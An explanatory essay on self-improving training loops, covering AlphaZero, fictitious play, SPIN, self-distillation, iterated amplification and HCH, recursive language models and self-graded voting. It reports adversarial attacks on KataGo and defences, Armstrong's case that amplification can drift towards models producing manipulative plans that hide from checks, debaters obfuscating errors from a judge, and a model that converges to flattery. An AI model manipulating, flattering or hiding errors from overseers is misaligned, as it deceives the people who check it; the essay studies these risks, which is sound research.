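*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration and AlphaZero as approximate forms of *policy iteration*, a classical method for improving a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing moves. Policy iteration scores each move by the result expected if the old policy made all the later decisions. With a single decision-maker, a new policy that chooses at least as well as the old one in every position by this measure is guaranteed to be at least as good overall, because switching to it one decision at a time never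 lowers the expected result.

A fixed point of the loop is a policy that the search can't improve. If the search considers every move in every position and values them all correctly, that policy is optimal, at least in a problem that has finitely many positions and always ends. The same is true of a game like chess if neither side can improve any move in any position, and this can be proved by reasoning backwards from the final positions.

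Real searches examine only some of the moves. Suppose a position has three moves, and the search examines only the two to which the network gives the highest probability.

| Move | Chance of winning | Network's probability | Target after the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0.3 | 0 |

The network wins 53% of the time on average. The search compares B with C, correctly picks B, and produces a target that wins only 50% of the time. Once the network has learned this target, it rates A even lower than before, and the loop stays at B.

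*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* identifies this weakness in AlphaZero, which can fail to improve if its search doesn't visit every available move. It proposes sampling moves without replacement, so that no simulation is wasted on a repeat. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search. The search in Hex tried every first move at least once.

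Even the Gumbel method guarantees improvement only under certain assumptions. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists the assumptions that value estimates are reliable and that each move's value is calculated correctly from the positions that follow it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such guarantees are unusual in this family of methods, which people often use just because they work. The network must also reproduce the improved moves accurately, in positions like those it will meet later.

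### Playing against a changing opponent

In a two-player game, a policy can improve against its latest opponent and get worse against others. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. If each new version learns the best reply to the last one, a player that always chooses rock is followed by one that always chooses paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, but the cycle repeats without any overall improvement.

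A common safeguard would also fail to stop the rock-paper-scissors cycle. AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only when a new one beat it in at least 55% of games, and every version in the cycle would pass that test.

Replying to the average of all past play works better. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock, then always chooses the best reply to the average of its past moves, switching to the new move when two are tied. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

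| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can gain per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.083 |
| 30 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 0.033 |
| 300 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 0.003 |

The last column shows how much the best reply gains against a player who picks moves at random with these frequencies. This gain shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds. The frequencies approach one third each, which is the Nash equilibrium.

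The simple cycle also uses each move a third of the time, but this matches the equilibrium only because the game is so symmetric. If a win with rock counts double, the cycle and its average stay the same, and an opponent who always plays rock would gain a third of a point per game against that average. A player who replies to the whole past instead approaches the new equilibrium of 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors.

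This procedure, called *fictitious play*, dates from 1951. In any two-player zero-sum game, where each player gains what the other loses, the average of all the versions converges, but the latest version remains easy to exploit. Engineers therefore have to keep the old versions and choose among them at random, or train a network to imitate the whole mixture.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, cite an argument that real games become less like rock-paper-scissors as the players get stronger. If so, a program that has beaten all its earlier versions should be close to unbeatable. They tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

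### Attacks on Go programs

KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers fixed that weakness and trained another adversary, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

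The second adversary won every game against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, enough for it to play well above the level of the best humans. Even with ten million continuations, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the same network still guided the search.

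If the players alternate colours, a player at equilibrium can't lose more than half its games on average. KataGo was therefore very far from equilibrium, and the win rates are only a lower bound on what an opponent could achieve. The results also formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which the adversary beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

Attackers didn't need a copy of the network to exploit the weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people used it successfully against several other strong programs.

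### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. Within months, KataGo had become almost immune to the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 continuations per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, the defender and the attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. All three defences lost to newly trained attackers.

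| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 continuations per move |
| --- | --- |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that one attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 continuations but only 27% at 65,536. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the computing used for the arms-race defender, won 81% of games at 512 continuations but only 4% at 4,096. Another attacker found a completely different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

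With a moderate amount of search, each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, because its training data still included games against them, so the arms race didn't cycle. However, each new attacker found another kind of ring. The rings looked much the same to a human and were equally easy for a human to handle, but what the network learned about one didn't carry over well to the next. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

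Because the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may never have to learn to judge a ring. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suggest training against far more varied attacks, or using methods that aim directly at equilibrium, as a program for the board game Stratego does. They didn't test either approach in Go. The newest network they attacked is from May 2024, so today's programs may be harder to beat.

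### Self-play with a fixed target

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) adapted self-play to text in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their method, SPIN, starts with prompts paired with good responses. In each round, the latest model writes its own response to each prompt. Training then makes the good response more likely, relative to the model's own response, than it was at the start of the round.

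SPIN's loss resembles the direct preference optimisation that made some traits grow in the experiments by Roe and colleagues, where each round pushed the model further from its start. SPIN trains the model to favour a fixed set of responses over the latest model's own, so training stops pushing the model once it matches that set.

If each round minimises the loss completely and the model can represent the result, the next model's probability for a response y is proportional to

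p_t(y) × (p_data(y)/p_t(y))^(1/λ)

Here p_t is the latest model, p_data is the distribution of good responses, and λ controls how closely each model stays to the previous one. Suppose that good responses use a certain phrasing 80% of the time, the latest model uses it 20% of the time, and λ = 2. The next three models use it 50%, 67% and 74% of the time.

Each round multiplies the log-odds gap between the model and its target by 1 − 1/λ, so by the slope test, the loop converges if λ is above ½. At λ = 0.4, the factor is −1.5, and the model would overshoot the target by more each round. Chen and colleagues recommend raising λ as the model nears its target.

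The theorem about where training stops shows that if the model already matches the data, no further training can lower the loss, whatever λ is. If it doesn't match, training would still change it for some λ, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the λ in use is one of these. The second result also assumes that the model is able to match the data.

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on the same collection of responses. SPIN raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. Continuing ordinary training on the good responses added less than one point.

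The fixed target also limits how well the model can perform, as the researchers point out. They describe the good responses as human data, but in these experiments the responses came from dialogues that OpenAI's models had produced.

### When preferences go round in a circle

Self-play can also use a judge's preferences in place of fixed responses. A player wins by writing a response that the judge prefers to the opponent's. The model writes several responses, the judge compares them, and training favours the winners.

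A judge's preferences may not form a ranking, especially when they combine the votes of many people. Suppose judges prefer detailed responses to short ones 70% of the time, friendly ones to detailed ones 60% of the time, and short ones to friendly ones 60% of the time. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because detailed would have to score higher than short, friendly higher than detailed, and short higher than friendly. If each version of the model learns the style that judges most prefer over the previous version's, the model goes from short to detailed to friendly and back to short.

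Averaging over past versions leads to a mixture of 25% short, 25% detailed and 50% friendly responses. The judges would prefer any single style to this mixture half the time. Detailed responses, for example, win 70% of comparisons with the short quarter, 50% with the detailed quarter and 40% with the friendly half, which averages 50%.

An equilibrium is only as good as the judges' preferences. If the judges prefer flattery to every alternative, the equilibrium is a model that always flatters. Self-play would reach it without cycling, and the usual signs of convergence would look normal.

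### A copy that knows more

A teacher can be better than the student even if both are the same network. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a 2026 method, engineers give one copy, the teacher, extra information that the student lacks, such as a worked solution. The student generates an answer. For each word of it, the teacher computes probabilities from the solution and the student's preceding words. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, with a stop-gradient on the teacher.

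A solution taken from an answer key is an outside signal. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave the teacher the model's own earlier attempt, so the teacher's only advantage is the chance to revise it.

Whether revising helps depends on two rates. Suppose each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. If a is the present accuracy, the next is

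a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f = f + (1 − f − b)a

The fixed point is f/(f + b), and the slope is 1 − f − b. With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, accuracy goes from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.696, and approaches 0.75. A model that starts at 0.90 drops to 0.84 and approaches the same limit from above. If f + b is at most 1, revision helps exactly when f(1 − a) is greater than ba.

Wu and colleagues measured both rates for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on problems from two mathematics contests. Its first attempts were right 53.8% of the time. They then had it attempt each problem ten more times, with different material in its context.

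| What the model saw | Fixed | Broken | Predicted limit | Accuracy after ten revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its full previous solution | 3.8% | 2.0% | 65.4% | 63.6% |
| Only its previous final answer | 7.0% | 4.0% | 60.6% | 59.3% |
| The full solution, with orders to check and correct it | 2.1% | 1.2% | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| A solution to a different problem | 14.4% | 13.8% | 49.6% | 50.6% |

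The unrelated solution led to the most corrections, but it also changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong and left the model worse than it started. The best results came from showing the model its full solution as "a previous attempt" and asking it to solve the problem independently.

The formula predicts the final accuracies well but underestimates how quickly accuracy rises. With constant rates of 3.8% and 2.0%, accuracy would reach only about 59% after ten revisions, not 63.6%. Some wrong answers are probably easier to fix than others, so early revisions would correct more of them than later ones.

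### Training the revisions into the model

Revising takes time on every question, so Wu and colleagues trained the model to give the revised answer directly. One teacher is given the first attempt and guides a student that is given only the question. Another teacher is given the second attempt and guides a student that is revising the first attempt. The teachers always use the initial model's parameters, while the latest model writes the attempts.

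With only these two terms, and if training fits each target exactly, the trained model's first attempt after n rounds has the same distribution as the initial model's attempt n + 1. More generally, its k-th attempt matches the initial model's attempt (n + 1)k. In the example with f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, one round raises the accuracy of the first attempt from 0.50 to 0.60 and that of the second from 0.60 to 0.696.

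If the initial model's revisions eventually stop depending on the starting answer, this training leads to the same point as endless revision. In the example, it never gets past 0.75. Training achieves the same improvement with less computation, but it makes the model worse whenever revision would. A designer can check for this before training by measuring f and b on a few hundred questions with known answers.

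The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the questions from five contests, without the answers. The table gives the average accuracy over all five.

| Model size | First attempt before training | First attempt after | Ten revisions before training | Ten revisions after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | 34.8% | 42.0% | 39.7% | 50.5% |
| 4 billion | 55.8% | 61.9% | 64.3% | 69.6% |
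| 8 billion | 60.1% | 64.2% | 66.3% | 72.2% |

On the two contests with measured rates, the trained 4-billion-parameter model reached 67.4% after ten revisions, slightly above the predicted limit of 65.4%. The two contests have only about 60 problems in total, so the difference is about one problem. The theory also leaves out much of what happens in real training, where the two students share all their parameters.

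Part of the gain was specific to the practice questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score rose by 6.1 points when it trained on the test questions themselves, but by 2.4 to 3.1 points when it trained on one contest and was tested on others.

A student can also get worse when its teacher is a better-informed copy of itself. CANON gives the teacher a solution that agrees with the majority of the model's own answers. In these tests, models trained with CANON scored below the untrained models at all three sizes. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 53.8% after training and 55.8% before.

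In one contest of 30 problems, the untrained model's most common answer was wrong on six. On those six, CANON lowered the share of correct answers from 5.7% to 2.3%, while training on revisions raised it to 12.8% and made the most common answer correct on two. The total number of problems with a correct most common answer stayed at 24 after training on revisions, so the model must have lost two that it previously got right.

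## Iterated amplification: training on a human who consults the model

*Iterated amplification* is another way to get better answers out of the same model. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next question. Building a stronger system out of several calls to the current model is called *amplification*, and the training step that follows is called *distillation*.

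In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed the method for tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge alone. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. An expert's overall judgement may be poor, and the real results take a decade to arrive. But a person could ask separate copies of a model about each design's usefulness, cost and risks, and then decide how to weigh the answers.

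The method resembles AlphaZero, with a person consulting copies of the model in place of the search. AlphaZero also learns from who won each game, but iterated amplification has no such score, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines answers.

### Four processes at once

Let H be the human and X the model. Christiano and colleagues run four processes in parallel:

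1. H answers sampled questions with X's help. H asks a subquestion, reads X's answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions gives a final answer. The software records each of these decisions.
2. A second network, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The software stores each question with its final answer.
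4. X learns to give those final answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

H′ saves human effort because it only learns how to split questions and combine answers, which takes far fewer examples than training X. But the training target for H′ also changes, because H′ has to predict how H would respond to X's answers, and those answers change as X learns. The first two processes therefore have to continue throughout training.

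At the start, X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, which H can then use to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* states that progress requires each round to gain more ability from amplification than it loses in distillation.

### The experiment

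Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with known answers. A hand-coded program played the part of H.

| Task | How the program splits a question | Calls to the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find where an item ends up after k repeats of a shuffle | Do half the repeats, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by two others | Find the values of the other two | 6,000 |
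| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the tree that contains a given point | Move to a point on the way to the label and ask again | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Suppose a shuffle moves the item in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 back to 1. To find where four shuffles move the item in place 1, the program queries X for where two shuffles move it. If X outputs 3, the program queries X for where two shuffles move an item in place 3. If X outputs 5, the program returns 5.

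The program could also ask *primitive questions*, such as where a single shuffle takes an item, and it always got the correct answer immediately. These answers brought outside information into the training loop.

For comparison, the researchers trained models on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification learned the same tasks with 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program and was at worst modestly slower. It took about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce the targets. Each target took between 3 and 10 calls to both networks, and training used each target about 10 times.

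The researchers used a running average of X over the last 1,000 batches, instead of its latest version, to answer subquestions. This average changes slowly, like the target copies in temporal-difference learning, and early experiments suggested that it made training steadier. They also started with small problems and raised the maximum size, from 8 up to 64, whenever X matched at least 85% of its targets.

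Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiment can't show whether people can split up real tasks, because a program took the person's place and the problems had a known way to be split.

### Why the loop can converge

A question has depth 0 if H can answer it without X. Otherwise, its depth is one more than that of its deepest subquestion. In the shuffling task, questions about two or three repeats have depth 0, those about four to seven have depth 1, and those about 32 to 63 have depth 4.

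Suppose every question has a finite depth, H always combines correct answers correctly, and X learns its targets perfectly. After one round, X is right at depth 0. In the next round, H gets correct answers to every subquestion of a depth-1 question, so X becomes right at depth 1. Each further round extends this by one level. In the shuffling task, five rounds are enough from any starting model.

The fixed point is also unique if H is consistent. Suppose two different models were fixed points, and take a question of the lowest depth at which they disagree. All its subquestions have lower depth, so the two models give H the same answers to them. H then reaches the same final answer in both cases, which contradicts the disagreement.

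This is a case of Banach's fixed-point theorem. Let the distance between two models be 2 to the power −d, where d is the lowest depth at which they disagree. Each round raises d by at least 1, which at least halves the distance. But by this measure, a single wrong answer to an easy question puts a model as far as possible from the correct one, so the theorem gives little protection against small mistakes in distillation.

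The argument also fails if questions can lead back to themselves. In the network task, the program finds the first step of a route by asking X for that same step. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbouring point, and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. The subquestion is no easier than the question, so correct answers can't just spread from easier questions to harder ones. X still learned the task, with the random neighbours supplying new candidates, much as a search does. In the extreme case, if a person forwards every question unchanged and repeats the reply, every model is a fixed point.

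### How errors grow

Now suppose that each step introduces a new error with probability 1%, and that one wrong answer anywhere below a question makes its answer wrong. If every question has two subquestions, accuracy at one depth is 0.99 times the square of the accuracy at the depth below. Answering a question of depth six takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 steps, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.99 to the power 127, or about 28%.

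The last column of the table shows what happens if H asks each subquestion three times and takes the majority answer, assuming the errors are independent.

| Depth | Steps | Accuracy without votes | Accuracy with votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 7 | 93.2% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 31 | 73.2% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 127 | 27.9% | 98.9% |

Voting turns an accuracy of a into 3a² − 2a³, as in the majority-vote example at the start. The accuracy at the next depth is then

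0.99 × (3a² − 2a³)²

This map has an attracting fixed point at about 98.9% and a repelling one at about 81%. If accuracy drops below 81% at any depth, it falls towards zero at greater depths. The higher fixed point disappears if each step introduces errors more than about 4.7% of the time. A designer who relies on three-way votes therefore has to keep the rate of new errors well below about 4.7%.

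Christiano calls the general problem *reliability amplification*, which means using a system that usually works to build one that fails much less often. If a system combines ten decisions that each fail 1% of the time, it fails almost 10% of the time. Suppose redundancy first reduces each decision's failure rate from ε to 3ε². Combining ten decisions then gives a failure rate of at most 30ε², which is lower than ε if ε is below 1/30. Starting from 1%, two rounds reduce the failure rate to 0.3% and then about 0.03%.

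For decisions with no single right answer, Christiano suggested that three copies discuss the problem, each propose an action, and vote for every proposal they approve of. The system picks one of the proposals with the most approvals. This helps if sound copies are better than chance at recognising good proposals. If they can't tell 99 good answers from one bad one and choose among them at random, the failure rate stays at 1%.

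Other conditions are also hard to meet. If one of the three copies is malicious and much more capable than the others, it may sway the vote in ways they can't detect. Discussion leaves less time to think about the problem. In a long plan, later steps may depend on reasoning that only one copy understands, so the others can't take over if that copy fails. And if all the copies make the same mistake on a question, voting won't correct it.

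The 2018 experiment didn't show a decay like the one in the table. In the shuffling task, X's accuracy at each depth was only slightly above that of the combined system one level deeper. Even the deepest questions needed only 31 steps, so a 1% error rate at each step would have given 73% accuracy. New errors were probably much rarer than that by the end, since the program made no mistakes in splitting or combining, the primitive answers were exact, and accuracy on the easiest questions quickly approached 100%. X could also learn a general rule instead of copying individual answers, which would make it less sensitive to scattered errors in its targets. Problem size increased gradually, so X had time to learn easier questions before harder ones depended on them. When subanswers were inconsistent, the program could return a question mark instead of a guess.

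People make mistakes when they split questions, and they rarely have an exact source for the simplest facts. So the experiment shows that errors need not accumulate, but not how fast they would accumulate with a human in the loop.

### The ideal limit

*HCH* ("Humans Consulting HCH") is an idealised version of the process. Suppose Hugh can ask a machine questions, and the machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If distillation were perfect, one round of iterated amplification would replace a model X with one that answers as Hugh would after consulting X. HCH is a fixed point of that map.

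Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, but acknowledged that it had many problems. A real system could only approximate it, for example by predicting what a person would say after consulting the same predictor. Such a system can't be more capable than the predictor inside it.

Even the ideal version might not be very capable. Ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask the level below, would do over a billion days of work in total. One optimist guessed that this might be enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but a sceptic replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

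A more basic objection is that HCH may have many fixed points. For example, a message might be so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it as their own answer. If the machine always returns that message, Hugh reads it and repeats it, so the machine has imitated him perfectly, much as a self-fulfilling forecast turns out to be accurate.

Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions if the questions are not *well-founded*, meaning that some chains of subquestions never end. Designers would then have to rule out the bad solutions rather than count on the training method to find the good one.

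One way is to number each question, require every subquestion to have a lower number, and have people answer questions numbered zero without help. By the argument about depth, this leaves only one solution. At zero nobody reads the machine's answers, at one people read only answers that others wrote without help, and so on, so the message can survive only if somebody invents it while working alone or distillation introduces it.

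The number has to be part of the question, because otherwise the model can't tell questions a person must answer unaided from those that allow more help. The rule also has to cover quick checks, because the message may still spread if people consult the model even about questions they could answer alone.

### Habits that repair themselves

A numbered HCH can still give bad answers if the people in it tend to pass on certain ideas. Ordinary ones, such as a framing of the problem, a sad tone, a good joke or a conspiracy theory, can survive inexact copying because each reader restores the missing parts. They are *attractors* in a loose sense, since people who read something close to them tend to write something closer still. A strange pattern of words that works like hypnosis is less likely to spread, because a small copying error would probably break it.

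Whether the idea spreads depends on how many answers each person reads. Suppose each person reads n answers, and each answer that contains the idea leads them to repeat it with probability r. While the idea is rare, its share is multiplied by about rn at each level. With ten answers, it spreads if r is above 10%, so it can spread even if most people who see it once ignore it.

These attractors can arise without malice, and some may be useful, such as a habit of careful reasoning. But an idea's ability to spread depends partly on human psychology, so the ideas that survive needn't be the best ones. Consulting more copies may not help, because they are all the same person. If Hugh has the wrong approach to a philosophical problem, every copy starts with that approach and may use it to interpret the other copies' answers.

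HCH may also never settle. Suppose messages have a maximum length, and the person always responds to the same inputs in the same way. A model is then a table with an answer for every possible message, and there are only finitely many such tables. Repeated rounds must eventually return to an earlier table, after which the sequence repeats, though this may take an enormous number of rounds. The cycle may consist of a single table, which is a fixed point, but it can also be longer. For example, if the person always gives the opposite of the model's yes-or-no answer, the answer alternates between yes and no forever.

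If the model can give probabilities, the same person turns a probability x of "yes" into 1 − x. With full retraining, the probability still alternates around the fixed point at 50%. It settles there with smaller steps, as the navigation forecast did, or with training on a mix of earlier versions. The distribution of answers is then stable, but individual answers can still contradict one another.

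Defenders of imitation reply that human research runs the same risks. If researchers would eventually solve a problem, a reliable enough imitation of them should solve it too, and if the imitation would end up in a strange attractor, so might the researchers. But HCH, unlike a research community, consists of copies of one person. Each copy can pass on only short texts and may have only days to learn the background, while researchers keep their memories and intuitions from one day to the next. A designer could include many different people and give them more time, but each added person may bring new bad ideas as well as good ones.

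### Which way repeated rounds drift

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* explains that the aim is a *corrigible* model, meaning roughly one that keeps its user in control and stays open to correction. The hope for iterated amplification therefore doesn't depend on the model learning every human value correctly. The agenda's claim is that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so a partly corrigible model becomes more corrigible as the rounds continue. One reason is that a model should easily predict that people would disapprove of being deceived or disempowered, even if it doesn't understand everything they value.

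Armstrong disputes this in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, arguing that the process is a random walk through possible minds, guided at each step by imperfect local tests, so there is no reason to expect a good final attractor. Suppose a person asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops at the first plan they like. Distillation will favour whatever produces acceptable plans fastest, which after a few rounds may be skilled manipulation. Checking for manipulation can also favour the copies that hide it best.

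The two positions differ on the ratio between the rates at which the person accepts manipulative and honest plans. Suppose 1% of plans are manipulative, and the person accepts 60% of those but only 20% of honest plans. If each new model learns from the accepted plans, the odds of a manipulative plan triple every round, and the share of manipulative plans rises from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45% and 71%. If the person, with help from the current model, instead accepts manipulative plans only a third as often as honest ones, the odds fall by two-thirds every round. Whether the model's help keeps that ratio below 1 as plans become harder to understand is an empirical question that the 2018 experiment didn't address.

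### Recursion with language models

Recent language models can do the splitting themselves. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long text outside the model and let the model write programs that examine the text and call other copies of a model on pieces of it. A maximum depth of 0 allows no such calls, 1 allows calls to ordinary models, and higher values let the called models make calls of their own. Their tests included finding pairs of entries that meet certain conditions and answering questions about large collections of code.

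| Maximum depth | GPT-5, pairs | GPT-5, code | Qwen3-Coder, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 43.9 | 58 | 17.3 | 66 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 62 | 23.1 | 56 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 66 | 19.0 | 54 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 58 | 21.1 | 44 |

Greater depth greatly improved results on pairs with GPT-5, which called the smaller GPT-5-mini for the parts, but it lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on code by 22 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's weaker average results at greater depth to programming errors, which each further level of calls passed on. The pairs test has only 20 questions, so small differences there mean little.

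*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with other models, found that a depth of 2 reduced accuracy. In one case, a model that was supposed to search a text for a number instead gave constants from nuclear physics it remembered from training.

How a system splits a question matters as much as how deeply it splits it. On a test of long chains of reasoning, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of problems by itself, 50.6% with recursion, and 65.6% with recursion and hints about how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, recursion lowered the score from 26% to 5.6% without hints, but raised it to 32% with them.

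Splitting can't supply missing facts, however (*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, 2026). The paper also found that a strong open model with 72 billion parameters could produce usable splits in most cases, but weaker models were less reliable.

These systems use amplification without the repeated distillation. Zhang and colleagues did try one round of training, in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned from 1,000 recorded runs led by a much larger one. Its scores on the four main tests rose by a median of 28%. The training focused on how to examine a text and delegate parts of it, so it resembles training H′ more than training X.

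### Measuring and stopping error growth

Errors can accumulate in long reasoning even if nobody splits the question into parts. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) reports that errors in fine-tuned language models can grow exponentially with the number of steps. It proposes a training penalty on the factor by which each step magnifies earlier errors. This factor acts like the slope of an update map, so the total error levels off if the factor stays below 1 by a fixed margin.

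One advantage of splitting is that a recursive system can discard the reasoning behind a subanswer once it has the answer, as *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out. A mistake in that reasoning can then affect other parts only if it changes the answer, whereas in a single long chain the faulty reasoning stays in the context and can affect later steps.

Checking can stop error growth almost completely when each step has one right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes.

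If a call is right with probability p and all the errors agree with one another, which is the worst case, the odds that the vote picks the right answer are

(p/(1 − p))^k to 1

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds are about 970,000 to 1, and the whole puzzle is solved correctly only 34% of the time. Raising k to 4 increases this to 99%. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of about one in a thousand for short responses, used a lead of 3, and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

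The calculation assumes independent errors, but some moves produced the same error more often than chance would predict, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding badly formatted responses and those longer than 750 tokens, which often contained confused reasoning. They also gave every call the strategy for solving the puzzle. The result shows how far voting can extend reliable execution, but the model didn't have to work out how to split the task, and most questions people care about don't have moves that are clearly right or wrong.

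Groups of language-model agents often do less checking. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes earlier measurements in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and by 4.4 when a central coordinator oversaw them. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what they measure, since *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines one such factor as the group's error rate divided by a single agent's and another as the extra computation that coordination failures cause. If n agents each do a necessary part of a task, the group's error rate is in theory at most n times a single agent's. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors lowers that limit to n/4 times.

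### Errors that nobody can find

A capable system could also split a question in a way that hides a mistake. In a *debate*, one model defends an answer and another attacks it, so that a weaker judge can decide between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how the defender could break its answer into so many parts that neither side can feasibly find the one that is wrong. The attacker then knows the conclusion is doubtful but cannot point to a specific error.

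The proposed remedy has the second model estimate the probability that each part is correct instead of picking out the faulty one. If each of 100 parts is independently 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. A judge who sees those estimates has a reason to doubt the conclusion even though every part looks convincing. Under the assumptions of the proof, a defender who can't tell which part is wrong can't exploit the small errors in the estimates.

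Similar arithmetic applies when each generation of models supervises the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) multiplied the estimated success rates of the separate steps to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. The result was 51.7% for debate, where random judging gives 50%, and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games.

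## Letting the model grade its own work

Searching, revising and splitting questions all improve the target before the model trains on it. Letting the model supply the reward itself, usually by a vote, takes less compute. The model answers a question several times, and training makes the most frequent answer more likely, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model gives the right one with probability p. The majority of three samples is then right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is the earlier majority-vote map. The loop moves p away from 0.5, towards certainty in whichever answer the model already favours. The vote adds no information about which answer is right, so it can only strengthen the model's existing preference.

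### Questions with many possible answers

If there are several wrong answers, the model doesn't need to be right half the time. Let p_i be the probability of answer i, and let the engineers choose one of the three samples at random when all three differ. Adding up the ways answer i can become the label gives

p_i → p_i(1 + p_i − S)

Here S is the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which is the chance that two sampled answers agree. An answer becomes more likely if its probability is above S and less likely if it is below.

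If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, S (the chance that two of its answers match) is 0.52, and the right answer falls to 35% after one round. If the 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, S is 0.22, and the right answer rises to 47%, 57% and 69% over three rounds.

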